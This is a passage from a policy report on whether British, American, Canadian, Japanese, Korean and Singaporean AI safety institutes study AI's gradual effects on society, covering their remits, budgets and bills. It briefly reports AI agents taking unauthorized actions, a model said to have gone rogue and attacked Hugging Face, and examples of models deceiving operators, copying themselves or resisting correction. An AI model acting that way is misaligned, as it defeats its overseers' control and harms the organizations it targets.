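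This counts as monitoring, though it lasted only eight months. It recorded what developers offered, which may differ a lot from what anyone used, and the researchers didn't check whether the connectors did what their publishers claimed. In March 2026, the AI Security Institute followed it with a study of 177,000 agent tools, filed under Societal Resilience and described as "a monitoring method". That study is the best public evidence of progress on the team's third step. However, the method will become monitoring only if someone runs it again, and data on agents' tools is only indirect evidence of how those agents affect people.

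The *Frontier AI Trends Report* also narrowed the task. AISI said it could identify effects closely tied to progress in capabilities, "as opposed to more diffuse economic or environmental effects". Two years earlier, the government had suggested that the institute might measure those diffuse effects. There is a good argument for the narrower scope, since AISI understands the models and other bodies know more about economies. But gradual disempowerment is a very diffuse effect, and this sentence in the report did more to exclude it from AISI's work than anything Kyle announced in Munich.

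The government seemed unsure how to interpret the chapter. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stressed that the findings came from controlled tests and were not "an assessment of real-world AI risks today". That caveat is fair for the model evaluations, but it fits poorly with a survey of 2,028 people about what they had been doing.

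AISI has done other work that touches on society. A pilot study it did alongside the government's new Future of Work Unit, published in February 2026, examined how much AI raises productivity on common workplace tasks. AISI has also developed a way to measure how far models could assist with fraud, and run large studies of persuasion and of voters' use of chatbots. Its partnership with Google DeepMind includes research for both organisations into AI's impact on economic activity.

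Studies of how people and organizations use AI, and of how it affects them, remain a small part of AISI's public output. Judging by titles and summaries, only about four of the 59 blog posts it published between the end of July 2025 and late October 2026 report data on these topics, and none of the latest 18 does. Those 18 are mainly about cyber capabilities, evaluation methods, agreements with other governments, and incidents in which AI agents took unauthorized actions, including one during AISI's own testing.

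Blog posts are a crude measure of the team's effort. Its main audience is the government, so some of its best work may be in briefings that few people outside Whitehall have read. That would be a reasonable way to advise ministers, but the public gets no warning from an unpublished series of measurements, and outside researchers can't check whether the method changed halfway through.

The subject has shifted since the summer because an agent's attack on a real organization needs a response this week, while a survey of loneliness can always wait until next quarter. If the same staff or managers handle both, they will probably keep postponing the survey, even if everyone involved thinks it matters.

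The team's aims appear to stand, but there has been little public sign of the team since spring 2026. AISI listed societal resilience among its research areas in mid-2026, and that May it included the subject in a new collaboration with Microsoft. By late October, AISI had not announced on its blog that the team had closed or given up its aims.

### The grants

AISI has also funded outside research on society. In April 2025, its *Strengthening AI resilience* announced Systemic AI Safety grants of up to £200,000 each for 20 projects. More than 300 groups had applied. Over 150 reviewers narrowed these to 82, which an expert panel assessed before AISI made the final choice.

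Several projects in the portfolio address topics closer to gradual disempowerment than AISI's own published research does. They include work on how automation affects machine operators' skills, training in AI risks for union workers, and the adoption of AI in local government decisions. A group at Ulster University worked on the use of AI agents in judicial decision-making. Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham set out to develop methods for investigating AI safety incidents and learning from them, which could provide a continuing source of evidence if someone adopted them. Other projects are more technical, such as those on the safety of agents that operate computers and on cooperation between agents in telecoms networks.

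AISI expected these projects to produce insights over the following 12 months. By late October 2026, it had not published a summary of their findings on its blog. Individual teams may well have published their own results, and academic papers often take longer than a year to appear. But policymakers who want to know what the program as a whole learned about a topic such as the loss of skill would have to piece the answer together themselves. Seed grants of this size and length are also better suited to developing a measure than to repeating it. If a project found a good test of operators' skills, someone else would have to fund repeating it in later years.

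Even if every project received the maximum, the program cost £4 million, about 6% of AISI's £66 million annual budget. By comparison, funding for the Alignment Project had reached £27 million by February 2026. The project is a coalition of AISI and outside partners that supports research on making AI systems behave as intended.

### Money and legal status

The grants are the only part of the societal work whose cost can be estimated from public figures. AISI does not break down its budget by team, so the share that goes to Societal Resilience is unknown, as is the number of people who work on it.

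In October 2026, the government promised AISI an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* describes the money as support for testing and research, which could include research on society. But ministers justified the wider package by citing cyber, biological and emerging AI threats. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) also announces £10 million a year for understanding how AI will reshape jobs and industry, but does not assign that work to AISI. An official deciding how to spend the £120 million could reasonably conclude that studying AI's effects on jobs was now another body's responsibility.

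AISI is a research organization within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Kyle renamed it, excluded bias from its work and gave it a new team through a speech, a statement and a letter, without needing a vote. In the letter, he wrote that he had "instructed" it to test models wherever they came from. A minister could add a duty to monitor society in the same way, and the next minister could remove it.

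This flexibility is mostly an advantage for model testing, because the threats change every few months, but it is a serious weakness for a ten-year series. Three prime ministers have held office since AISI opened. In the founding paper, the government promised to maintain the institute's 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, but only if the institute could show that it still needed the money. No similar promise covers any particular line of research, so a new director could end a survey by not commissioning the next round.

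### Where disempowerment fits

Gradual disempowerment is not among the risks listed in the founding paper, the announcement or the agenda. Its absence from the founding paper is unsurprising, since Kulveit and colleagues published their account more than a year later. Donelan's mention of unaccountable power implies part of the idea, as do the effects on democracy and trust that the institute was supposed to evaluate. In the 2025 agenda, AISI worried that AI could erode individual autonomy as people delegate more decisions to it, and that overreliance could become widespread.

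In these texts, "loss of control" means something different from gradual disempowerment, although it sounds closer and politicians use it more often. The founding paper's examples are models that deceive their operators, copy themselves or resist correction, none of which gradual disempowerment requires.

The government's warnings in November 2026 had the same ambiguity. AISI's directors briefed the Prime Minister on the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The letter warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham responded that humans must always retain control over AI systems. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*,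 he added that elected governments serving the public must shape AI's future. This second point is much closer to disempowerment, because it concerns who governs as well as whether humans control AI systems. But the new task he gave AISI was to publish details of international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, not to find out whether the public was losing influence.

AISI could study much of the subject under its existing agenda. Overreliance, emotional dependence, AI-generated content and the labor market relate to all three of the domains that worry Kulveit and colleagues, and no minister has ruled any of them out. The harder problem is the agenda's focus on *resilience*, which directs attention to failures. The agenda treats the labor market as a possible threat to economic stability and overreliance as a possible cause of accidents. The team would have good reason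 to investigate the hypothetical benefits office if its staff were missing hundreds of wrong decisions. But if the AI made very few mistakes and the staff no longer mattered, the office would look resilient, and the four priorities would give the team no reason to go back.

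## The remit of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, works on national security, foreign competitors and technical standards. None of its published tasks is to find out how American AI changes the lives of the people who use it, so it would have even less reason than AISI to study those effects. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, had a vaguer remit that could have included this work, though it was already moving toward security before it was renamed.

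### The old remit and the new one

The institute opened in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. According to Nextgov/FCW's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024), it was meant to support the tasks President Joe Biden had given the department in an executive order a month earlier. That order also covered civil rights, consumers and workers, but left most of those subjects to other parts of government.

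The institute's May 2024 strategy set three goals: to advance the science of AI safety, to spread good safety practices, and to support cooperation among people working on AI safety. NIST summarized its reasoning in two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. A director could have used these goals and principles to justify almost any study, including one of loneliness among chatbot users, but the goals did not require such a study.

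The institute's practical work soon leaned toward security. In November 2024, under President Biden, it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes joint testing of models in fields such as nuclear and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The founding members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, none of which is responsible for employment, schools or the census. More than ten agencies now take part.

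Howard Lutnick, President Donald Trump's commerce secretary, turned the institute into CAISI on 3 June 2025. He complained that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gives the center six tasks:

- to write guidelines on AI security and help industry develop voluntary standards
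- to sign voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for national security risks
- to compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, and assess the adoption of foreign ones
- to look for security holes and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems
- to coordinate testing with the defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies
- to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

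Carvao (2025), writing the next day, found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory. Lutnick promised both that security standards would no longer limit innovators and that the center would hold AI systems to security standards.

The announcement uses the word "safety" only in the old institute's name. It doesn't mention "public safety", which the taskforce's founders had put beside national security. It also omits bias, privacy, consumer protection, emotional dependence, jobs and trust in institutions. Lutnick left these topics out without comment, whereas Kyle explicitly excluded a topic when he renamed AISI.

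### What counts as demonstrable

Lutnick wanted the center's evaluations to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He didn't define "demonstrable". It could mean a risk that a tester can demonstrate on a model, as AISI did with its simulated company, or a risk for which good evidence already exists.

Neither reading of the remit is well suited to societal-scale effects. Model tests can't detect them, and a center that waited for good evidence before measuring them would never start.

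The criterion is easier to meet when harm arrives suddenly. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. The next day, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told a hearing that the attack showed how urgent CAISI's mission was. NIST has since announced guidance from the center on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. Lutnick's list doesn't mention American models escaping control, but he introduced it with "such as", so the center could take up the subject once the problem was obvious. Gradual disempowerment is unlikely to produce a single event that makes the problem so obvious.

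Two of the six tasks come close to social research, but only for foreign AI. If millions of Americans started asking a Chinese chatbot about Taiwan, CAISI could reasonably study how widely they used it and whether its answers were slanted. None of the six tasks calls for a similar study of an American chatbot that people ask about immigration. The methods would be much the same, so technical difficulty can't be the whole reason for the difference.

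### What the center does now

In September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. CAISI has been renamed again and is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

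The center gets most of its access to American models before release through voluntary agreements. It announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, and had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, and that the agreements support testing in classified settings. The agreements also allow assessment after release, but for the same purpose of understanding capabilities and national security risks.

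Chinese models are easier to obtain because their developers often publish them for anyone to download. CAISI has evaluated several from DeepSeek, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and later assessed GLM-5.2 from Z.ai.

The center's work on government purchasing brings it closest to the hypothetical benefits office. It has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, evaluate AI during procurement. Such an evaluation could keep a poor model out of the office, but it would take place before the staff began to rely on the model, so it couldn't show whether they would keep reading its drafts. NIST has also used workshops and published research to review how practitioners monitor AI systems after deployment, and that review might help someone design a follow-up.

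The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the center more tasks. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, sorts these and the tasks set earlier by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick into four groups: bringing AI experts into government, developing evaluations and standards, monitoring AI progress, and sharing the results. "Monitoring" here mostly means tracking what models can do and how far the United States is ahead of China. The plan assigns the study of AI's effects on jobs to the Labor Department.

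Even on national security, other agencies now lead part of the work. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, calls for agencies to develop a classified way to measure models' cyber abilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* says the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency have 60 days to do this. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) also lists NIST. The most likely explanation is that NIST has a supporting role. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, thought the scheme might build on CAISI's existing evaluations.

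Under the order, developers can choose to give the government a covered model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that the order does not authorize compulsory licensing.

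In April, the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments, and that the center's testing seems to have had little influence on the government's decision that summer to restrict two Anthropic models.

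Burns's successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November, the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House*, 2026). Some observers hope that being closer to Trump will bring the center money and attention, while critics fear that officials will alter or mute its findings.

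### What H.R. 9363 would require

Congress has never passed a law establishing CAISI, so a commerce secretary can rewrite its tasks as easily as a British minister can rewrite AISI's. Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would give the center a legal basis and rename it again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated 22 June, would have the center measure risks from AI systems, "including national security risks and economic security risks". The center's director would evaluate American and foreign systems, work on defenses against attacks such as model theft and tampering, and offer developers voluntary testing. The director could publish evaluations but wouldn't have to, and would have no power to regulate.

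The director would also "assess trends with respect to the development of artificial intelligence" in the United States and in adversary countries, and another program in the bill would track the capabilities and limitations of AI systems over time. Both would be monitoring, but of what the systems can do, and the bill calls for comparing American and foreign systems against technical milestones. It would not require anyone to measure whether people's own abilities were falling as the systems improved.

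The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, and the center's legal basis would expire five years after enactment. Five years is a reasonable time to test models before Congress reconsiders the center, but it is short for a study of society, since even the steady decline in the earlier office example would take longer to detect.

### Could "economic security" include jobs?

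The bill doesn't define economic security. In everyday speech, the term includes a family's ability to pay the rent, which a wave of layoffs would clearly threaten. A director who wanted to study job loss could argue that Congress had chosen a broad term and left its meaning open. The bill lists cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as examples of economic and national security risks, but they follow the word "including", so they don't exclude others. The bill would also let the director take any further action necessary to measure the risks.

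This argument is weaker than it looks. Lawyers usually read a vague term in light of the words around it, and here those words concern weapons, hacking and foreign adversaries. The bill lists officials from science policy, energy, defense, homeland security and intelligence whom the director must consult, but it covers the Labor Department only through a catch-all for other relevant agencies. It also ties economic security to the "characteristics and capabilities" of AI systems, which a tester can examine without studying workers.

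NIST has already used the phrase "economic security" for a project on manufacturing productivity, which a factory could increase by laying off half its staff. The project, a recent one with the research organization MITRE, is called the "AI Economic Security Center for U.S. Manufacturing Productivity", and NIST expects it to help companies make valuable products more efficiently.

The strongest evidence comes from a much larger bill that Obernolte drafted with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics add questions about AI to federal surveys, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. When Obernolte wanted data on how people and firms were using AI, he explicitly assigned the task to statistical agencies.

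Some kinds of dependence on AI fit the center's remit better than others. If most American hospitals sent their bills through one AI company, the risk of its system failing for a week would fit easily under "economic security", because the failure could disrupt a large industry and would come from an identifiable system. Millions of people relying on chatbots for company would fit poorly, unless the chatbots came from an adversary. The benefits office's reliance on AI would fit only if someone might tamper with the system.

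A determined director could use the bill to study concentrated dependence in important industries, and perhaps to test which jobs a model can do. Counting lost jobs would stretch the bill's wording, and measuring lost influence would stretch it further. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, so the secretary would also have to be willing to allow this work.

### Two bills and an election

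H.R. 9363 is separate from the larger Great American AI Act, though Obernolte led both and both would write the center into law. The larger bill, a 269-page discussion draft from June 2026, would authorize $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029, move it out of NIST, and let it license the private organizations that audit AI developers. It would also bar states for three years from regulating how developers build models, a provision most Democrats disliked. H.R. 9363 contains none of this, though it would allow the commerce secretary to study moving the center.

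Obernolte and Trahan then tried to pass their ideas in pieces. The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 unanimously on 25 June. The safety rules for developers went into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which is under a different committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the Science Committee's bills had reached the House floor, and that Obernolte hoped to combine the pieces for a vote in December.

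Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a Politico report that Trahan is now reworking the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would require audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement. H.R. 9363, like any other bill, will have to start again if it doesn't become law before the new Congress meets in January.

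The center has support in both parties. The Science Committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported raising its funding to $100 million a year. Democrats may well give it more money next year, but the changes Trahan reportedly wants concern developers and their models, and wouldn't direct the center to study the public.

### How much money it has

Published figures for CAISI's budget range from $10 million to $55 million, mainly because they measure different things. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. The center also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, so it has about $15 million to spend this year. This explains why Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while the Associated Press puts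 it at about eight times.

*NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* (Cummings, 2026) gives the highest figure, reporting that CAISI received $55 million in the 2026 spending bill. If the other reports are right, that can't be the center's own appropriation. It probably refers to funding for all of NIST's AI work.

| Amount per year | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| $10 million | The most Congress appropriated for CAISI in fiscal 2026 |
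| $15 million | That appropriation plus half of the two-year loan |
| $20 million | The ceiling in H.R. 9363 |
| $27 million | The administration's request for fiscal 2027 |
| $55 million | Probably all of NIST's AI work in fiscal 2026 |
| $84 million | The Institute for Progress's estimate of what CAISI's tasks would cost |
| $100 million | The ceiling in the Great American AI Act draft |

The two ceilings are authorizations, which allow Congress to spend money but don't provide any. Obernolte thinks $20 million is too little. In committee, he offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. Transformer attributes the lower number to a House rule that stops bills from exceeding a limit set by the committee in charge of spending.

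The Institute for Progress arrived at $84 million by estimating how many people each task would need, after talking to evaluation organizations and looking at staffing at bodies such as AISI. It assumed a full cost of about $350,000 a year for each technical employee. The four groups of tasks account for $52 million, and computing, contractors and other staff make up the rest. A minimal center that ran basic evaluations would cost $26 million, close to what the administration requested.

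The estimate seems reasonable, though the think tank is campaigning for a bigger CAISI. Its report acknowledges that AI may automate labor and "replace a large share of human interactions", and that this will make policy harder. But the report costed only the tasks the government had assigned, and none of them would measure either change in the American population. The closest task is some analysis of how people build models into real systems and how the use of models is evolving. Even if CAISI had as much money as AISI, it might have none set aside for a household survey.

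### Whether the narrowing was wise

The administration's defense is partly about competence. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wants CAISI to focus on "what NIST is really good at", meaning standards, which he thinks will help AI spread through many industries. Obernolte sees CAISI's evaluations as a "regulatory toolbox" for the agencies that already oversee particular sectors. In MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, he adds that it would be unhealthy for every new administration to create its own AI agency. On this view, CAISI should evaluate a medical model's capabilities and leave its effects on hospitals to health regulators.

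Some advocates of stronger oversight liked the new focus too. Brad Carson, president of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the attention to security vulnerabilities and to risks from both American and foreign models. He thought the next question was whether the center would have enough resources and authority.

These are good reasons for a center with $15 million not to monitor AI's effects on all of American society, but they are less convincing about who will do so instead. A health regulator can use CAISI's toolbox to decide whether a model is accurate enough for hospitals. No sectoral regulator, however, is responsible for problems such as people having fewer friends or generally losing influence over institutions.

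Four months before Lutnick's announcement, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, responded to AISI's new name with *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). It argued that security is about attackers, while safety also covers accidental failures. It warned American policymakers that a government that studies only misuse would overlook AI malfunctions, which could be disastrous in a power grid or a financial market.

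The attack on Hugging Face made this objection look prescient. But the objection supports testing models more thoroughly, which CAISI could do with its present methods. Such testing still wouldn't show whether people who rely on AI had lost skills of their own. The Center for AI Policy was also willing to leave the value of preventing bias open to debate, and noted that emotional harm had become a highly partisan subject.

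Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice goes further, telling the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights, and favors secrecy over public explanation. Those risks are closer to the subjects that Lutnick left out. Secrecy would be especially damaging to monitoring.

Members of Congress who want NIST to study effects on communities can expect resistance. At the meeting where it approved H.R. 9363, the committee also considered a bill on measuring data centers' energy and water use. Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, had planned an amendment to help NIST understand the effects on surrounding communities. She said the Republican majority threatened to withdraw the bill if she offered the amendment, so she didn't. Chairman Brian Babin replied that he encouraged robust debate. Water use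 is far easier to measure than influence, and people disagree much less about what the measurements mean.

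## Societal mandates in Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore

The British and American institutes both turned toward national security in 2025. Their counterparts in Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore have kept the word "safety" in their names. Japan's institute uses a broad definition of AI safety and South Korea's is backed by a law, which might push those two toward studying AI's effects on society.

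Research on society costs money, and repeating the same measurement every year costs more. An institute may therefore mention society in its mission statement but study it only once, or never.

### Canada

François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's innovation minister, launched the Canadian institute on 12 November 2024. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), the institute is housed in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a federal department, and has initial funding of C$50 million over five years. That averages C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of AISI's budget. The announcement does not mention a founding law. The institute does its research through agreements with the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which funds projects that researchers propose, and the National Research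 Council, which carries out projects the government wants.

The announcement opened with dangers to the public, including disinformation campaigns and election interference. Academica's *Canada launches AI-focused institute* summed up the institute's subject as "societal, technical, and ethical challenges". But the institute was given the narrower task of understanding the risks of advanced AI systems and developing measures against them. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, a 2026 briefing for ministers facing questions in Parliament, describes the institute's purpose in almost the same way.

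More than half of the money, C$27 million, goes to the research program at CIFAR. CIFAR promised to take a multidisciplinary approach to short-term and long-term risks and to extend existing Canadian research in areas such as detecting AI-generated content, evaluating advanced models, protecting privacy, and making sure organizations adopt AI safely in high-risk settings. A researcher could reasonably cite that last topic when seeking funding for a study that plants errors in a benefits office. According to CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024), the program took its first priorities from the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A research council guides the program, with members from CIFAR, the National Research Council and Canada's three national AI institutes.

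In July 2025, the Canadian institute and CIFAR joined AISI in funding alignment research, which studies AI systems. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, said the work would make powerful systems reliable and help them serve "societies here at home and around the world" (Government of Canada, 2025). He described society as eventually benefiting from the research, but the announcement does not require anyone to study AI's effects on it.

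Like AISI's grants, and for the same reason, grants for projects that researchers propose are a poor way to fund a long series of measurements. The National Research Council could run such a series if ministers made it a priority. So far, the government has named cybersecurity and projects with other countries' institutes as the priorities for the council's stream.

### Japan

Japan's institute opened on 14 February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body, according to the EU-Japan Centre's *Launch of AI Safety Institute*. By August 2025, 12 ministries and agencies and five related organizations were taking part in it (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2025). The institute's budget is hard to find in its public materials.

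Japan has no law devoted to its AI safety institute. The Government of Japan's *Act on the Promotion of Research, Development and Utilization of AI-Related Technology* (2025) treats AI as a foundation for the country's economic and social development. It has chapters on general principles, basic measures, a national AI plan and a new AI Strategy Headquarters, but none on the institute.

The Japan AI Safety Institute defines AI safety broadly. *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025) takes a human-centered view in which a safe system must also be fair, secure and transparent and must protect privacy, to reduce risks to society. Those risks can be physical, psychological or economic, so the definition as written covers loneliness and lost wages.

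However, the guide is for developers and providers who want to evaluate their own AI systems. It covers what to test, who should test it, when and how. A company could use it to check whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly, but even if every company in Japan did so, the tests would not measure whether hiring in Japan had become fairer.

The Japan AI Safety Institute has three tasks: to research safety standards and evaluation criteria, to study how to carry out evaluations, and to work with similar bodies abroad. Its earlier overview, from January 2025, mentions a "survey" of safety standards, checking tools, cybersecurity and technology against disinformation. This survey examines documents and products and does not question members of the public.

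The guide is also the institute's best-known output. It first came out in September 2024, a week before a companion guide on red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. In July 2026, the Japan AI Safety Institute published a version that covers AI agents. Unlike most mission statements, the guide turns wording about society into practical instructions for testing. It is updated regularly, but it isn't a form of monitoring because each new version changes the questions.

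### South Korea

The South Korean institute opened in November 2024, before the AI Basic Act gave it a legal footing. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, the National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024, and it was to take effect on 22 January 2026.

That body belongs to the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large public laboratory. At the launch, its first director, Kim Myung-joo, stressed that the body was not a regulator and would make sure safety rules did not become obstacles for companies. Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* also reported worries that the body was short of staff because of its position inside the laboratory.

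As passed, Article 12 of the act allows the science minister to run the institute. The institute's purpose, according to a ministry release carried by Smart City Korea (2024), is to protect people's lives, bodies and property from the risks of AI. The work listed in the article is mostly research on risks, safety policy, evaluation methods, technology and standards, along with international cooperation. The institute could study AI's effects on society under this article, but it isn't required to.

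Several provisions of the act outside Article 12 concern society. The national plan for AI must include responses to changes in education, labor, the economy and culture, according to Pháp luật và Phát triển, a Vietnamese legal publication. The article headings published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) include one on the impact assessment of "high-impact AI" and another, Article 38, on surveys, statistics and indicators.

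The benefits office would probably count as a user of high-impact AI. The *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, defines the category to include AI that public bodies use to decide who qualifies for services. APC (2025), a network of civil society groups, describes a South Korean government push to use AI to identify welfare recipients and detect fraud.

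The institute describes a broader role for itself than the law requires. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Policy* lists "AI technology impact assessment" and humanities and social science research on AI ethics and literacy among its core responsibilities. These could cover almost everything a monitor would want to know, but the organization chart suggests other priorities. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *Organization* shows three research and policy sections, for policy and international work, evaluation, and technical research. None of them mentions societal effects in its title or list of tasks. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Assessment* begins its examples of risks that need national attention with models that could help make chemical or biological weapons or get around human oversight.

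In a typical project, it worked with Singapore's institute to test whether AI agents leak data while doing routine tasks. This publicly funded research matters to anyone whose medical records pass through such an agent, but the test examines only the agent.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank that generally warns against burdening AI companies, wants the institute to do more. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) proposes amending Article 12 so that the institute could evaluate systems already in use, monitor incidents and publish its findings. This would bring it closer to AI's real effects, but monitoring incidents may miss gradual changes that never cause a noticeable incident, such as a clerk slowly forgetting the benefits rules.

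### Singapore

In May 2024, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, designated the Digital Trust Centre, a research center at Nanyang Technological University, as Singapore's AI safety institute. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* reports that the center has a S$50 million grant. The grant began in October 2022, before the institute existed, and also covers work such as training researchers and helping businesses experiment with data sharing, so it is a poor measure of the institute's own budget.

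Much of its testing concerns language and culture. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in Malay, and an answer that seems harmless in one country may repeat an insulting stereotype in another. The institute and Japan led tests of whether models' safeguards work in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* lists the five kinds of harm the tests covered: violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, privacy and jailbreaking (using prompts to get around a model's safeguards).

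IMDA's red teaming challenge of late 2024 came closer to social research because it needed people who knew the cultures involved. It brought together 54 experts in linguistics, sociology and cultural studies from nine countries, and more than 300 others took part online. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*, participants tried to get four language models to produce cultural stereotypes, in English and in regional languages. Campaign Asia reported that 86.1% of the bias incidents took only one prompt.

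That figure shows that the participants rarely needed elaborate tricks. It doesn't show how often ordinary users get biased answers, because the participants were looking for bias and the percentage covers only the attempts that succeeded. The challenge was funded research on a social topic, but it again tested the models. IMDA could have tracked the bias over time by putting the same questions to newer models. Instead, IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a challenge about data leaks, with more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries. Data leaks were a sensible topic for a tester, since companies were connecting models to more of their data, but the results can't show whether the bias got better or worse.

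The institute also has a program called Societal Impact Studies, the most explicit commitment of its kind among the four. It covers AI's effects on "individuals, institutions, and broader societal structures", and its examples are emotional dependency and *cognitive offloading*, the habit of letting a tool do one's thinking. These are close to two of the worries about reliance described earlier, that a chatbot replaces a friend and that a clerk loses the skill to decide a case. The program appears to be a later addition. The Digital Trust Centre's *About us* listed the institute's initial areas of interest as testing, model design, content assurance and governance, with nothing specifically about society. Singapore's remit seems to have widened while the British and American ones narrowed.

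However, published studies from this program are hard to find. Until some appear, the program is a statement of intent, and the evidence about Singaporeans comes from other organizations.

One of those bodies is IMDA itself. In a written answer to Parliament, the digital ministry, MDDI (2026), pointed to IMDA's annual report on the digital economy, which has been published since 2023 and has included data on AI adoption. The agency that oversees the safety institute therefore measures AI adoption repeatedly, but the report does not measure dependence.

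The other is the Institute of Policy Studies, a Singaporean research center. It surveyed 3,713 citizens and permanent residents in late 2025 and found that 64% used AI chatbots. Ngo (2026) reported the results in *One in five Singaporean seek personal advice from AI chatbots*. The article also reports that 81.2% search for information with chatbots, which can't be a share of everyone surveyed if only 64% use chatbots at all. The percentages for particular uses must therefore refer to chatbot users. If the one-in-five figure does too, about 13% of all residents seek personal advice from chatbots. An institute that wanted to track emotional dependency could start by repeating this question every year and publishing the result as a share of both chatbot users and all residents.

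### The Singapore Consensus

More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025 to discuss what AI safety researchers should work on. They included staff from the British, Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean institutes and from several leading AI companies. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sorts the priorities into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after their release.

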